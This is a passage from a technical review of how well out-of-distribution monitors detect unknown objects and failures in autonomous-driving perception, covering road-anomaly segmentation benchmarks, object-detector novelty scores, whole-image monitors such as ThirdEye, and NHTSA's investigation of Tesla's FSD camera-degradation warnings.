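Li and colleagues ask whether a method can recognise any input from any other distribution, which is a demanding standard. A safeguard that falls well short of it can still be worth having. For example, a monitor that catches four out of five novel objects with few false alarms removes some risk, as long as the rest of the car's design doesn't assume that it catches all of them.

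Developers of a driving system can also narrow down which novel objects matter, since far fewer kinds of object are likely to turn up in a lane than appear in ImageNet-21k. They could list the likely ones and use the list to choose training outliers or negative labels. The 6.0% miss rate is somewhat encouraging, but it required the exact name of every novel object, so it doesn't show how well broad labels such as "large animal" or "lost cargo" would work. The list would also leave out any object nobody had thought of.

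Another option is to define the extra class by what makes an object dangerous. Objects in the class "anything solid on the road surface" have more in common than those in "anything else in the world", so this class may come closer to what Li and colleagues require of an "unknown" class. It could help a great deal with the sofa, which is dangerous mainly because it is in the way. It would help less with the horse-drawn carriage, which the self-driving car already treats as an obstacle but may expect to move like another car.

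## Evidence from road-scene segmentation

A car's camera records a whole street, whereas most ImageNet pictures show one main object. An unknown object in a street scene is therefore a small patch of pixels that the network labels wrongly in an otherwise ordinary picture. Five datasets test whether the network's confidence drops on that patch.

### The five datasets

The oldest dataset comes from *Lost and Found* (2016), a paper about lost cargo and other small hazards. The dataset contains 112 video sequences from 13 street settings, with 2,104 labelled frames and 37 kinds of obstacle, such as a tyre, a toy car and a piece of timber. The paper reports no softmax result because it used stereo geometry to look for obstacles, which needs no classifier.

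Fishyscapes, by Blum and colleagues, has a real and an artificial part. For the real part, they took 375 Lost and Found frames, labelled the whole image instead of just the road, and dropped scenes where the hazard was a child or a bicycle, since Cityscapes contains both. For the artificial part, Fishyscapes Static, they pasted cut-out objects such as dogs, sofas and boats into Cityscapes scenes to make 1,030 images.

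StreetHazards is fully simulated. Hendrycks and colleagues placed 250 3D models in a driving simulator, which gave them correct lighting and shadows. The models include refrigerators and cows but also whales and pirate ships, and some are not a realistic size.

*Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis* (2019) introduced RoadAnomaly, a set of 60 pictures from the web showing animals, rocks, lost tyres, rubbish bins and construction equipment on or near roads. *Pixel-wise Anomaly Detection in Complex Driving Scenes* (2021) left the set out of its main experiments because it was too small.

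SegmentMeIfYouCan, by Chan and colleagues, has two test sets with hidden labels. RoadAnomaly21 extends RoadAnomaly to 100 web images with 26 types of unknown object, which can appear anywhere in the scene and cover 14% of all pixels. RoadObstacle21 has 327 images from Switzerland and Germany with 31 types of obstacle, such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps. It evaluates only the road area, and obstacles cover 0.12% of the pixels.

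### What softmax confidence scored

The table gives results for the Hendrycks–Gimpel softmax rule, applied to each pixel. FPR95 follows the road convention and counts false alarms.

| Test set | Pictures | Average precision | FPR95 (false alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found, filtered | 1,043 | 30.1% | 33.2% |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | 275 | 1.8% | 44.8% |
| Fishyscapes Static | 1,000 | 12.9% | 39.8% |
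| StreetHazards | 1,500 | 6.6% | 33.7% |
| RoadAnomaly | 60 | 20.6% | 68.4% |
| RoadAnomaly21 | 100 | 28.0% | 72.0% |
| RoadObstacle21 | 327 | 15.7% | 16.6% |

Most of these figures date from when each dataset was introduced. The exceptions are Lost and Found, which Chan and colleagues scored in 2021 after removing children and bicycles, and RoadAnomaly, whose figure comes from a comparison in *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Elger, 2026).

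Even the lowest false-alarm rate in the table is too high for practical use. On RoadObstacle21, finding 95% of the obstacle pixels means wrongly flagging 16.6% of the road pixels, or about 57 for every obstacle pixel found.

FPR95 also provides evidence of confident mistakes. On RoadAnomaly21, the threshold that catches 95% of anomalous pixels also flags 72% of normal ones. The remaining 5% of anomalous pixels therefore had higher confidence than those 72% of normal pixels. So softmax networks were highly confident about at least some pixels of unknown objects. The same reasoning applies, less strongly, to the other test sets.

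Chan and colleagues also tried the other scores from image classification. ODIN raised average precision by about five points on both of their test sets. An ensemble did worse than plain softmax on both, with an average precision of 1.1% on RoadObstacle21.

### False alarms along boundaries

Softmax confidence drops wherever one known class meets another. Suppose a pixel well inside a car has logits of 8 for "car" and 1 for "road", which gives a softmax output of 0.999. On the car's edge, both logits might be 7, which gives an output of 0.5. A confidence-based detector then flags the pixel as out-of-distribution, although both classes are known.

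Every street image contains many such edges, and their pixels easily outnumber those of a small obstacle. This probably explains part of the gap between the two versions of Lost and Found in the table. The filtered version includes only the road and the obstacles, whereas Fishyscapes also includes buildings, trees and parked cars, with all their outlines. Anomalous pixels are also rarer in Fishyscapes, which alone lowers average precision.

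The highest logit is less affected. In the example it falls only from 8 to 7 at the edge, because the other class's logit is at a similar level when it becomes the highest. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that this is why the highest logit did better than softmax on StreetHazards, where it cut FPR95 from 33.7% to 26.5%. Many boundary pixels still caused false alarms.

### Objects absorbed into the road

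Mislabelling an obstacle as road is more dangerous than mislabelling it as another kind of obstacle. *Standardized Max Logits* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2021) shows a segmentation network labelling dogs on a road as "road". A planner that relies on this label would not register an obstacle to brake for. If the network had labelled the dogs "car", the planner would at least have treated them as obstacles.

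Jung and colleagues traced part of the problem to differences between classes. Networks trained on Cityscapes produce higher top logits for some classes, such as "road", than for others. An unknown object labelled "road" can therefore have a higher top logit than a real train labelled "train". If a novelty detector uses one threshold for all classes, any threshold that flags the object will also flag the train.

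### Standardised logits

The remedy of Jung and colleagues compares each pixel with others that received the same label. It needs no retraining and has four steps:

1. Run the network over its training pictures and, for each predicted class c, record the mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c of the top logit.
2. For a new pixel with top logit L and predicted class c, compute the score (L − μ_c) / σ_c.
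3. Near every boundary between predicted classes, replace the score with an average from neighbouring pixels further from the boundary.
4. Smooth the result over a wider area to remove isolated odd pixels.

Suppose "road" pixels have a mean top logit of 12 with a standard deviation of 1.5, and "train" pixels have a mean of 7 with a standard deviation of 2. A dog pixel misclassified as "road" with a logit of 9 would be rated more familiar than an average train pixel. If each logit is standardised using the mean and standard deviation of its predicted class, the dog pixel scores −2 and the train pixel 0, so a threshold of −1 flags only the dog.

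On the hidden test images of Fishyscapes Lost & Found, average precision rose from 1.8% with softmax to 31.0%, and FPR95 fell from 44.8% to 21.5%. On Fishyscapes Static, FPR95 fell from 39.8% to 19.6%.

Standardising the logits helps only if new images resemble Cityscapes, the dataset used to calculate the means and standard deviations. In Yan and Elger's comparison on the small validation sets of SegmentMeIfYouCan, standardised logits had a lower average precision than softmax, at 22% against 40% for anomalies and 19% against 43% for obstacles. The sets contain only 10 and 30 images, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the drop is consistent with Chan and colleagues' remark that methods built on Cityscapes statistics perform worse when the scenery changes.

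Standardisation also can't help with a dog whose "road" logit is 12. It then scores 0, like average asphalt.

### Training on pasted objects

Outlier exposure for driving needs examples of unknown objects in street scenes. Researchers usually cut objects out of general photo collections such as COCO and paste them into Cityscapes images. The network then learns its usual labels for the street pixels and a different target for the pasted ones.

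Methods differ in the output they train the network to produce on outlier pixels. The "maximised entropy" method rewards outputs spread evenly over the 19 classes. PEBAL (2022) gives the network an extra option to abstain and trains it to produce high energy (a low value of the negative-energy score) on pasted pixels.

In tests by Chan and colleagues, maximised entropy far outperformed every other method. Average precision was 85.5% on RoadAnomaly21 and 85.1% on RoadObstacle21, where FPR95 fell to 0.8%. On the Fishyscapes Lost & Found validation images, however, FPR95 was 37.7%, only slightly better than the 40.5% for softmax. Average precision there rose from 5.6% to 44.3%, so training seems to have helped with many pixels but not with those classified most confidently.

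PEBAL, by contrast, had an FPR95 of only 4.8% on those Fishyscapes images but 44.6% on RoadAnomaly. Its average precision on RoadObstacle21 was 5%, below that of plain softmax.

One suspected reason for such uneven results is that training with pasted objects makes the network respond to foreign textures. Mu, Chen and Xu (2026), in *LARAD*, argue that a network trained this way can miss a traffic cone or a rubbish bin in the lane, because their textures are familiar from the roadside. They moved such objects from the background of Cityscapes images onto the road and added over 6,000 of these edited images to their training data. This raised average precision on RoadAnomaly only from 92.1% to 94.1%, but RoadAnomaly may contain few such objects.

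Training on outliers can also harm ordinary segmentation. Blum and colleagues used the "void" areas of Cityscapes, a readily available source of outliers, as an extra class. Detection improved, but the network's intersection over union (IoU) on the normal classes fell from 80.3% to 70.4%. IoU is the area where prediction and truth overlap, divided by the total area they cover. Mu and colleagues avoid this drop in IoU by freezing the original network and training only an added branch.

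### Networks that predict whole masks

Older segmentation networks choose a class for each pixel separately. Newer ones such as Mask2Former predict a set of regions, typically 100. For each region q, the network outputs a probability c_qk for every class k and a mask, which gives each pixel x a value m_q(x) between 0 and 1. The score for class k at that pixel is

P_k(x) = c_1k · m_1(x) + c_2k · m_2(x) + …

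and a simple anomaly score is 1 − max P_k(x).

Unlike softmax outputs, these class scores don't have to add up to one at each pixel. If no mask covers a pixel, all of its class scores are low, which is close to the "none of the above" option that softmax lacks.

A mask network can still assign an unknown object to a known class with high confidence. Suppose a sofa is in the lane, where the road region has a class probability of 0.98 and a mask value of 0.15, and a car region has 0.90 and 0.20. Multiplying each pair gives class scores of about 0.15 for road and 0.18 for car. The anomaly score is one minus the highest class score, or 0.82. But if the road mask covers the sofa with a value of 0.97, the road score is 0.95 and the anomaly score is 0.05.

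RbA ("rejected by all", 2023) flags regions that do not fit any known class. Mask2Anomaly (2023) uses a score much like the one above, and adds training to separate known from unknown regions and a clean-up step to reduce false alarms.

RbA has versions with and without outlier training. Without it, RbA had an average precision of 78.5% and an FPR95 of 11.8% on RoadAnomaly, compared with 20.6% and 68.4% for softmax. Outlier training improved these figures to 85.4% and 6.9%. Most of the improvement over softmax therefore didn't require outlier training, although some of it may be due to a stronger underlying network rather than to the masks.

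Yan and Elger's own method also uses no outliers and targets objects on the road. It finds the road region, fills in its outline and treats any gap inside as a possible obstacle. CLIP then compares each gap with descriptions of the 19 Cityscapes classes. If CLIP's confidence in any class exceeds 0.8, the method treats the gap as a known object, and otherwise as an anomaly. Average precision on Fishyscapes Lost & Found rose from 17.2% for the method they built on to 67.4%, and to 75.0% with a few extra descriptions such as "an unexpected object on the road".

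Both steps can fail on a high-confidence mistake. If the road mask covers the object, the mask has no gap to examine. If CLIP classifies a horse-drawn carriage as a car with more than 80% confidence, the method does not flag it, much as a softmax threshold would not.

### The best recent results

Each cell below gives average precision and then FPR95, both in per cent. The Fishyscapes column is Lost & Found.

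| Method | Outliers in training | RoadAnomaly21 | RoadObstacle21 | RoadAnomaly | Fishyscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | No | 28.0 / 72.0 | 15.7 / 16.6 | 20.6 / 68.4 | 6.0 / 45.6 |
| Standardised logits (2021) | No | – | – | 25.8 / 49.7 | 36.6 / 14.5 |
| Maximised entropy (2021) | Yes | 85.5 / 15.0 | 85.1 / 0.8 | – | 44.3 / 37.7 |
| PEBAL (2022) | Yes | 49.1 / 40.8 | 5.0 / 12.7 | 45.1 / 44.6 | 58.8 / 4.8 |
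| RbA (2023) | No | – | – | 78.5 / 11.8 | 61.0 / 10.6 |
| RbA (2023) | Yes | 90.9 / 11.6 | 91.8 / 0.5 | 85.4 / 6.9 | 70.8 / 6.3 |
| Mask2Anomaly (2023) | Yes | 88.7 / 14.6 | 93.3 / 0.2 | 79.7 / 13.5 | 69.4 / 9.5 |
| UEM (2025) | Yes | 95.6 / 4.7 | 94.4 / 0.1 | 92.9 / 9.0 | – |
| PixOOD (2026) | Not stated | 68.9 / 54.3 | 88.9 / 0.3 | 96.4 / 4.3 | 93.6 / 0.5 |
| Yan and Elger (2026) | No | – | – | 75.6 / 28.9 | 75.0 / 11.2 |
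| LARAD (2026) | Yes | 96.6 / 2.5 | 90.6 / 0.07 | 94.1 / 4.0 | 77.8 / 11.6 |

The figures come from comparisons by Chan and colleagues, Yan and Elger, and Mu and colleagues. UEM and PixOOD both use DINOv2 features. Nayal, Salloum and colleagues (2025) note in *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation with Foundation Models* that UEM needs outliers in training. Mu and colleagues don't state whether PixOOD needs them too.

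Detection has improved greatly since 2021. At LARAD's false-alarm rate on RoadObstacle21, the number of wrongly flagged pixels per obstacle pixel found falls from 57 to about 0.25.

Differences of a few points between recent methods are less reliable. For Mask2Anomaly on Fishyscapes Lost & Found, Yan and Elger report an average precision of 69.4%, but Mu and colleagues report 46.0%. One figure may come from the public validation images and the other from the hidden test images.

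A good result on one dataset also doesn't guarantee a good result on another. PixOOD has the best average precision in the table on RoadAnomaly, but its FPR95 is 54.3% on RoadAnomaly21, which grew out of the same collection. Nayal and colleagues report a similar drop in performance on ADE-OoD, which isn't limited to road scenes. RbA had an FPR95 of 82% on that dataset, and Mask2Anomaly had 87%. Older benchmarks also include little variation in weather, so *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) introduced one with more varied conditions.

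Speed also matters for a runtime monitor. LARAD processes about 14 frames a second on a powerful desktop graphics card, so a car at 50 km/h travels about a metre between results. Mu and colleagues list 5.5 frames a second for RbA on different hardware, at which the same car would travel about 2.5 metres between results.

### How confident was the network about the objects it missed?

Raising the confidence threshold slightly would catch out-of-distribution objects that the monitor narrowly missed, with a few more false alarms. To catch an object that the network labeled with full confidence, the monitor would also have to flag most of the ordinary road.

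Benchmark scores pool pixels from all objects, so a network that misses a small part of every object can score the same as one that misses a few objects entirely. For example, two networks could be tested on 100 unknown objects of equal size. Network A has low confidence on 95% of each object's pixels and high confidence on the other 5%. Network B has low confidence on every pixel of 95 objects and high confidence on every pixel of the other five. If the pooled pixel scores are identical, so are AUROC, average precision and FPR95. A monitor that raises an alarm when at least half of an object's pixels have low confidence detects all 100 objects with network A but misses five with network B, and no reasonable threshold would catch those five.

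Chan and colleagues counted objects as well as pixels. They treated an object as found if its overlap with the flagged area exceeded a quarter of their combined area. With softmax, the test missed 204 of the 262 anomalous regions in RoadAnomaly21 and 255 of the 388 in RoadObstacle21. With maximised entropy, it missed 85 and 136 respectively. All methods performed worse on small objects.

These counts are worrying, but they don't measure confidence either. An object can count as missed because the network classified it as road with high confidence, because its score fell just short of the threshold, or because the flagged area extended far beyond it. In the last case, a car would still have received an alarm. Chan and colleagues also chose the threshold that best balanced pixel-level precision and recall, and a safety engineer might choose a different one.

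The closest available evidence is a set of plots by Jung and colleagues, which show the range of confidence for normal and unknown pixels in Fishyscapes Static. The two ranges overlap within each predicted class. However, the plots cover individual pixels rather than whole objects, and the unknown objects were pasted into the images.

None of these studies sorts the objects it missed by the network's confidence in its predictions for them. One could do this with existing data by recording the predicted class and median confidence for every unknown object, then comparing that confidence with the network's confidence on ordinary pixels of the same class. The evidence so far shows that segmentation networks are sometimes very confident about parts of unknown objects, but how often they are confident about a whole object on the road is unknown.

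### Trading coverage for fewer errors

A monitor can also reject doubtful pixels to keep the error low among the rest. *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2024) tested this on three networks trained on Cityscapes: PSPNet and two versions of DeepLabv3+, one built on the large ResNet-101 and one on the small MobileNet-v2.

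Their score is a Mahalanobis distance computed on the network's 19 class outputs instead of its internal features. They fitted it to as many as a million correctly labelled training pixels per class. The monitor rejects a new pixel that lies too far from its predicted class.

Coverage is the share of labelled pixels that the monitor accepts, and risk is 1 − IoU for those pixels. Henriksson and colleagues set example requirements of at most 15% risk and at least 50% coverage. They then applied the networks to Cityscapes and three other driving datasets. The table shows the coverage remaining at 15% risk.

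| Test pictures | PSPNet | DeepLab, MobileNet | DeepLab, ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes validation | 99.2% | 98.2% | 98.7% |
| KITTI-360 training | 94.6% | 62.2% | 98.3% |
| KITTI-360 validation | 86.2% | 46.4% | 93.5% |
| BDD100K, United States | 0.08% | 0.06% | 0.61% |
| BDD100K, Israel | 0.16% | 0.01% | 0.07% |
| A2D2, south-eastern Germany | 0.27% | 0.01% | 42.7% |

On the Cityscapes validation images, the monitor lowered PSPNet's risk from 17.5% to 15% by rejecting less than 1% of the pixels. It also worked fairly well on KITTI-360, which comes from another German city and follows the Cityscapes labelling rules. On the American and Israeli images, it had to reject almost all the pixels. Even with the best network, keeping half the pixels in those images required raising the risk limit to 28.6%.

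A small change in the pass mark would change some of the results. DeepLab with ResNet fails on A2D2 with 42.7% coverage, but it would have passed with a limit of 15.24% instead of 15%.

On several datasets, PSPNet's risk rose as the monitor became stricter, because the monitor was rejecting correct pixels and keeping wrong ones. This means the network's outputs looked more typical where it was wrong. Confidence is known to fail in the same way, and here the failure occurred on known classes in unfamiliar places.

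The study scores only the 19 known classes, so it doesn't test unknown objects. The datasets differ in country, camera position and labelling rules, and some of the measured errors are disagreements about labels. A2D2, for example, has a separate class for drivable cobblestone. The results are optimistic because Henriksson and colleagues fitted the range of thresholds to each picture, which they say is infeasible in a moving car.

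Coverage also weights all pixels equally. A monitor that keeps 50% of an image might have rejected the sky and the buildings, or the pavement and the people on it.

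## Evidence from object detectors and whole-image monitors

In segmentation, even an unknown object gets a confidence score that a monitor can check. An object detector may label a sofa in the lane "car" with high confidence, or it may draw no box around the sofa, which leaves the monitor no score to check.

Many object detectors propose regions that might contain something, then compute a score for each known class and one for "background". They output a box only if its highest known-class score exceeds a cut-off. If the region around the sofa scores 0.85 for "car", a monitor that flags low confidence accepts the box. If the region scores 0.05 for "car" and 0.93 for "background", the detector outputs no box, and the monitor has no score to check. Low confidence in every known class therefore removes an object from a detector's output, whereas in a classifier it would raise an alarm.

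Training encourages detectors to ignore unknown objects. Annotators don't draw boxes around objects outside the class list, so the loss penalises the network for detecting them. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 paper by Dhamija and colleagues for the point that unknown objects end up as background. Segmentation training on Cityscapes is more neutral because void pixels don't affect the loss.

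### Unknown objects with a box

*SAFE* (Wilson, Fischer and colleagues, 2023) compared novelty detectors on boxes drawn by Faster R-CNN, a common object detector. One version of Faster R-CNN was trained on the driving dataset BDD100K. The novel images were everyday photographs from OpenImages and MS-COCO containing none of the BDD100K classes. Any box in these photographs was therefore a mistake that the novelty detector had to flag.

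The table shows the share of these mistaken boxes that each method accepted, with the threshold set to accept 95% of normal boxes. All rows except the last use ResNet-50 as the underlying network.

| Method | Missed, OpenImages | Missed, MS-COCO | AUROC, OpenImages / MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 79.0% | 80.9% | 77.4% / 75.9% |
| ODIN | 58.9% | 62.9% | 76.6% / 74.4% |
| Energy | 55.0% | 60.1% | 79.6% / 77.5% |
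| Mahalanobis distance | 60.2% | 57.7% | 86.9% / 84.9% |
| Nearest neighbours | 44.5% | 47.3% | 88.4% / 87.5% |
| VOS | 35.5% | 44.3% | 88.5% / 86.9% |
| SAFE | 16.0% | 32.6% | 94.6% / 89.0% |
| SAFE with RegNetX | 14.0% | 21.7% | 96.0% / 93.9% |

Softmax confidence missed about four in five mistaken boxes. The test excludes boxes below a confidence cut-off, which probably worsened this result because the remaining mistakes and correct boxes all had fairly high confidence. But an object detector in a car also drops low-confidence boxes, so the test is fair for a monitor that checks only the remaining ones.

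VOS (virtual outlier synthesis) retrains the object detector. It fits a bell curve to the features of each known class, samples artificial outliers from the sparse edges of the curves, and uses these outliers to train the part of the network that classifies boxes.

SAFE leaves the object detector unchanged and adds a small network that checks each box. To train this network, Wilson and colleagues made a slightly altered copy of every training image x:

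x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)),

where J is the object detector's loss, θ stands for its weights and y for the correct output. The formula resembles ODIN's, but ODIN shifts the pixels to raise confidence, whereas this shift raises the loss. The small network learns to distinguish the features of altered objects from those of clean ones. For a new box, its output is the novelty score. No real outliers are necessary, and on BDD100K any ε between 1 and 20 would still have beaten VOS.

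The features come from four layers that include batch normalisation, which rescales values using averages from the training data. Those averages don't suit unfamiliar images, so the rescaled values can be abnormally high. Wilson and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that these high values produce high logits and overconfident mistakes. Another explanation is that objects share features, as a donut and a bagel do, and both explanations could be right for different objects. The batch normalisation explanation fits poorly with the assumption that unfamiliar objects produce weak responses.

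SAFE still missed some objects that resemble a known class. In one photograph, the object detector labelled parts of an aeroplane "truck" and "car", and SAFE accepted both boxes. The horse-drawn carriage could cause the same problem.

It is unclear how well these results carry over to street scenes. Everyday photographs differ from driving images in many ways besides the objects in them, and SAFE may partly be detecting those other differences. Ilyas and colleagues point out that no test image contains both known and unknown objects. On a street, a sofa in the lane would appear among ordinary cars.

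SAFE was also less consistent when the known classes came from PASCAL VOC, a general photo collection. With ResNet-50 and MS-COCO as the novel set, its AUROC was 80.3%, compared with 83.5% for plain softmax, but it missed fewer of the mistaken boxes (47% versus 71%).

### Unknown objects without a box

The comparison by Wilson and colleagues leaves out unknown objects that the object detector didn't draw a box around. Ilyas and colleagues counted these objects too. They trained three detectors on NuImages, another driving dataset, and tested them on real street scenes with labelled obstacles. One was an ordinary detector, one used VOS, and one had an extra class for unknown objects.

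Each cell shows the share of unknown objects found, followed by the number of false boxes.

| Test set | Unknown objects | Ordinary | VOS | Extra class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle | 557 | 25.5% / 144 | 2.9% / 17 | 85.2% / 471 |
| RoadAnomaly | 731 | 60.9% / 6,772 | 39.8% / 2,359 | 57.3% / 1,222 |
| Lost and Found | 1,928 | 28.7% / 3,932 | 17.3% / 921 | 64.6% / 2,565 |

The test counted every box from the ordinary object detector as a claim to have found an unknown object, even if the box was labelled "car", so the detector's false positives presumably include many correct boxes around ordinary vehicles. The detector drew no matching box for about three quarters of the objects in RoadObstacle.

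VOS did well in the previous comparison but found only 16 of the 557 RoadObstacle objects. It only trains the network to classify proposed boxes, so it can't find objects that have no box.

A rough example combines the two sets of results. Suppose 100 obstacles lie on the road, and the object detector draws boxes around 25 of them. A novelty detector with SAFE's 16% miss rate flags 21 of those boxes. The other 79 obstacles cause no alarm, so the whole system's miss rate is 79%. The numbers come from different networks and images and don't predict any real car's performance, but the example shows that a system can miss most obstacles even when its novelty detector misses few of the boxed ones.

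The counts don't show why the boxes are missing. The network might have confidently classified the obstacle as background, or its best class score might have fallen just below the cut-off. It might also have drawn a box that fitted the obstacle too loosely to count. Many of these obstacles are small and far away, so the object detector might have missed known objects of the same size too.

### An extra class for unknown objects

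The extra class in the table is a version of the "unknown" class that Vernekar and colleagues tested on simple clusters of points. To create its training examples, Ilyas and colleagues asked ChatGPT for objects that would be unusual in a street and got a list of 90, including household items and animals. They then used the image generator Stable Diffusion to paint such objects into real street scenes, either in place of a known object or on an empty part of the road.

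The image generator didn't always follow the prompt. In 1,307 cases it replaced a car with another car, which would have taught the network to treat ordinary cars as unknown. Ilyas and colleagues used Grounding DINO, which detects objects described in a text prompt, to catch these cases, tighten the boxes and remove boxes around empty road. Restoring the replaced cars raised average precision for cars from 51.0% to 54.7%.

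The training set had 10,702 images with 82,197 known objects and 15,604 artificial unknown objects. The object detector trained on it treated unknown objects like any other class and drew boxes around them.

Average precision for object detectors depends on how closely a predicted box must match the true one, and the main measure averages it over minimum overlaps (intersection over union) from 50% to 95%. The best version for each test set reached 57.6% on RoadObstacle, 39.2% on Fishyscapes and 29.4% on RoadAnomaly. Grounding DINO with several text prompts and no special training reached 48.5%, 22.7% and 22.7% respectively. The gain depends on the network, since a version with a ResNet-50 scored 48.8% on RoadObstacle, almost the same as prompting alone.

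RoadAnomaly was the hardest of these test sets. Its pictures often show groups, such as a flock of sheep, while the training images contained at most three artificial objects. On this set, the detector with the extra class found slightly fewer objects than the ordinary object detector but produced less than a fifth as many false boxes.

The method seems to work even for objects that are not on ChatGPT's list. Ilyas and colleagues removed the 20 listed objects that also appear in the test sets and trained again. Average precision fell by at most 1.5 percentage points with the ResNet-50. With Grounding DINO, it fell by 3.6 points on Lost and Found, but it fell by 4.1 points when they instead removed 20 objects that appear in none of the test sets. The losses therefore seem to come from less variety in training rather than from the missing names.

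This result is more encouraging than those for vision-language classifiers, which missed over half of the novel pictures unless they were given the true names. Li and colleagues considered it unrealistic to obtain representative outliers for autonomous driving, yet 90 kinds of artificial object were enough for the network to find most real obstacles on two of the three test sets, though it still missed 15% of the objects in RoadObstacle and 35% of those in Lost and Found. A network may be able to learn to detect unusual objects on the road without learning every kind.

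The extra class also lowered the object detector's average precision for known classes from 40.8% to 38.8%. The loss was 1.2 points for cars, 0.9 for pedestrians, 2.4 for motorcycles and 3.5 for bicycles. Ilyas and colleagues found the largest losses in classes that were both rare and often painted over. Using only a quarter of the artificial objects kept most of the benefit, with 46.4% on RoadObstacle instead of 48.7%, and reduced the loss for known classes to 0.4 points. For a car, it might well be better to give up a little obstacle detection to protect cyclists.

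### Monitors that judge the whole image

Some driving networks, such as Nvidia's DAVE-2, turn a camera image directly into a steering angle instead of predicting boxes or classes. DAVE-2, a small network common in research, has no softmax output, so a monitor has to detect problems from the image or from signals inside the network.

SelfOracle looks only at the image. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a few numbers and then tries to rebuild it. The reconstruction error for an image with d pixel values is

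e = [(x₁ − x₁′)² + … + (x_d − x_d′)²] / d,

where x′ is the rebuilt image. An autoencoder trained on sunny roads should rebuild a sunny road well and a snowy one badly, so a high error indicates an unfamiliar image.

Averaging over the whole image makes this score insensitive to small objects. Suppose an image has 44,800 pixels with an average squared error of 0.010. A sofa that covers 400 pixels with an error of 0.100 raises the average only to 0.0108. Fog that doubles the error everywhere raises it to 0.020, so a threshold set to detect the fog could easily miss the sofa.

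Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022), in *ThirdEye*, proposed using attention maps instead. An attention map shows how strongly each pixel affects the network's output. For a driving network f, it starts from the gradient

h(x) = ∂f(x)/∂x.

Single gradients are noisy, so ThirdEye makes 20 copies of the image, adds random noise to each, and averages the resulting maps. In DAVE-2's maps, the important pixels lay along the lane edges during normal driving, but many lay in the background shortly before a failure.

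ThirdEye reduces each map to one number, which is either its average brightness, its change since the previous frame, or an autoencoder's error in reconstructing it. Stocco and colleagues call these numbers confidence scores, but they don't come from class outputs and have little in common with softmax confidence.

### Predicting failures in a simulator

Stocco and colleagues tested both monitors in a driving simulator, where DAVE-2, trained in sunny weather, steered a car around a track at 30 mph. A failure occurred when the car left the road, and the monitors had to raise an alarm one, two or three seconds beforehand.

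The tests included 349 failures. About a third occurred in unfamiliar conditions, such as night, rain, snow and fog. The rest occurred in ordinary sunshine and involved deliberately damaged versions of DAVE-2, such as ones trained with wrong labels.

The table compares SelfOracle with the version of ThirdEye that measures changes between maps. Recall is the share of failures predicted, and precision is the share of alarms that were correct. Both are averages over the three warning times.

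| Test | ThirdEye, recall / precision | SelfOracle, recall / precision |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme weather and darkness | 100% / 30% | 87% / 23% |
| Milder weather | 96% / 34% | 98% / 23% |
| Damaged networks in sunshine | 100% / 69% | 74% / 48% |
| Average | 99% / 44% | 86% / 31% |

These figures use the highest score within each one-second window. Using the average score instead, as SelfOracle's developers had done, lowered recall to 67% for ThirdEye and 61% for SelfOracle. The method of combining frame scores therefore affected recall more than the choice of monitor did.

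The damaged networks failed on familiar sunny images, which a pure novelty detector should accept. SelfOracle still predicted 97% of these failures one second ahead and 54% three seconds ahead, probably because a car about to leave the road has an unusual view of it, so the image becomes unfamiliar once the mistake is under way. ThirdEye, which uses information from inside the network, predicted all of the failures even three seconds ahead.

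ThirdEye's advantage over SelfOracle in unfamiliar weather is less certain. Stocco and colleagues mainly compare the monitors by F3, which combines precision and recall but gives recall more weight, and report an average of 85% for ThirdEye and 57% for SelfOracle. Much of that gap comes from extreme conditions, where they report an F3 of 33% for SelfOracle, although its average precision and recall there would give about 68%. Averaging over very uneven simulations could explain some of this discrepancy, but the precision and recall figures seem a safer guide.

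Neither monitor is ready for a road car. Stocco and colleagues set the thresholds for an expected false-alarm rate of 5% in normal driving, or about three false alarms a minute if the monitor checks one window per second. The tests also used a small network in a simple simulator, and none of the failures came from an unknown object in the lane.

Reconstruction has done less well than other approaches on driving images in general. On simulated and real images with artificial weather effects or adversarial changes, novelty detectors based on distances between features gave the best and most consistent results, closely followed by those based on density. Results from reconstruction and from generative adversarial networks (GANs) varied more from one kind of change to another. Frequent small changes, such as dirt on the lens, motion blur and bad weather, also expose weaknesses in current methods.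 Even altering single pixels, as an ageing sensor does, can noticeably change their performance, so a monitor that works with a new camera might need retesting as the camera ages.

### Tesla's camera monitor

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, has a monitor of this general kind on public roads. FSD is a camera-only driver-assistance system that the driver must supervise. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it added software meant to detect when the cameras' view has degraded and warn the driver.

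The US regulator NHTSA is investigating Tesla's FSD software for an alleged failure to detect reduced visibility and warn the driver appropriately. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), dated 18 March, opened engineering analysis EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. NHTSA lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, and plans to examine six more recent incidents that may be related.

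In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras' view, such as glare or airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's records showed more crashes with missing or late alerts, and in each of these FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Vehicles are very familiar objects, so these crashes don't involve a novel class. They resemble the missing boxes in one respect, because a monitor that checks only detected objects can't report a car that FSD has not detected.

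Tesla began work on an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes. In its summary of the investigation's earlier stage, NHTSA mentions Tesla's public statement that a "direct photon-counting" method eliminates the degradation caused by glare. At the time, the agency didn't know when Tesla had released the update to the monitor or which cars had it.

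Nine crashes can't show how often the monitor fails, because calculating a miss rate also requires the number of times it correctly warned a driver about fog or glare. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labels prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and the agency believes some may have gone unreported.

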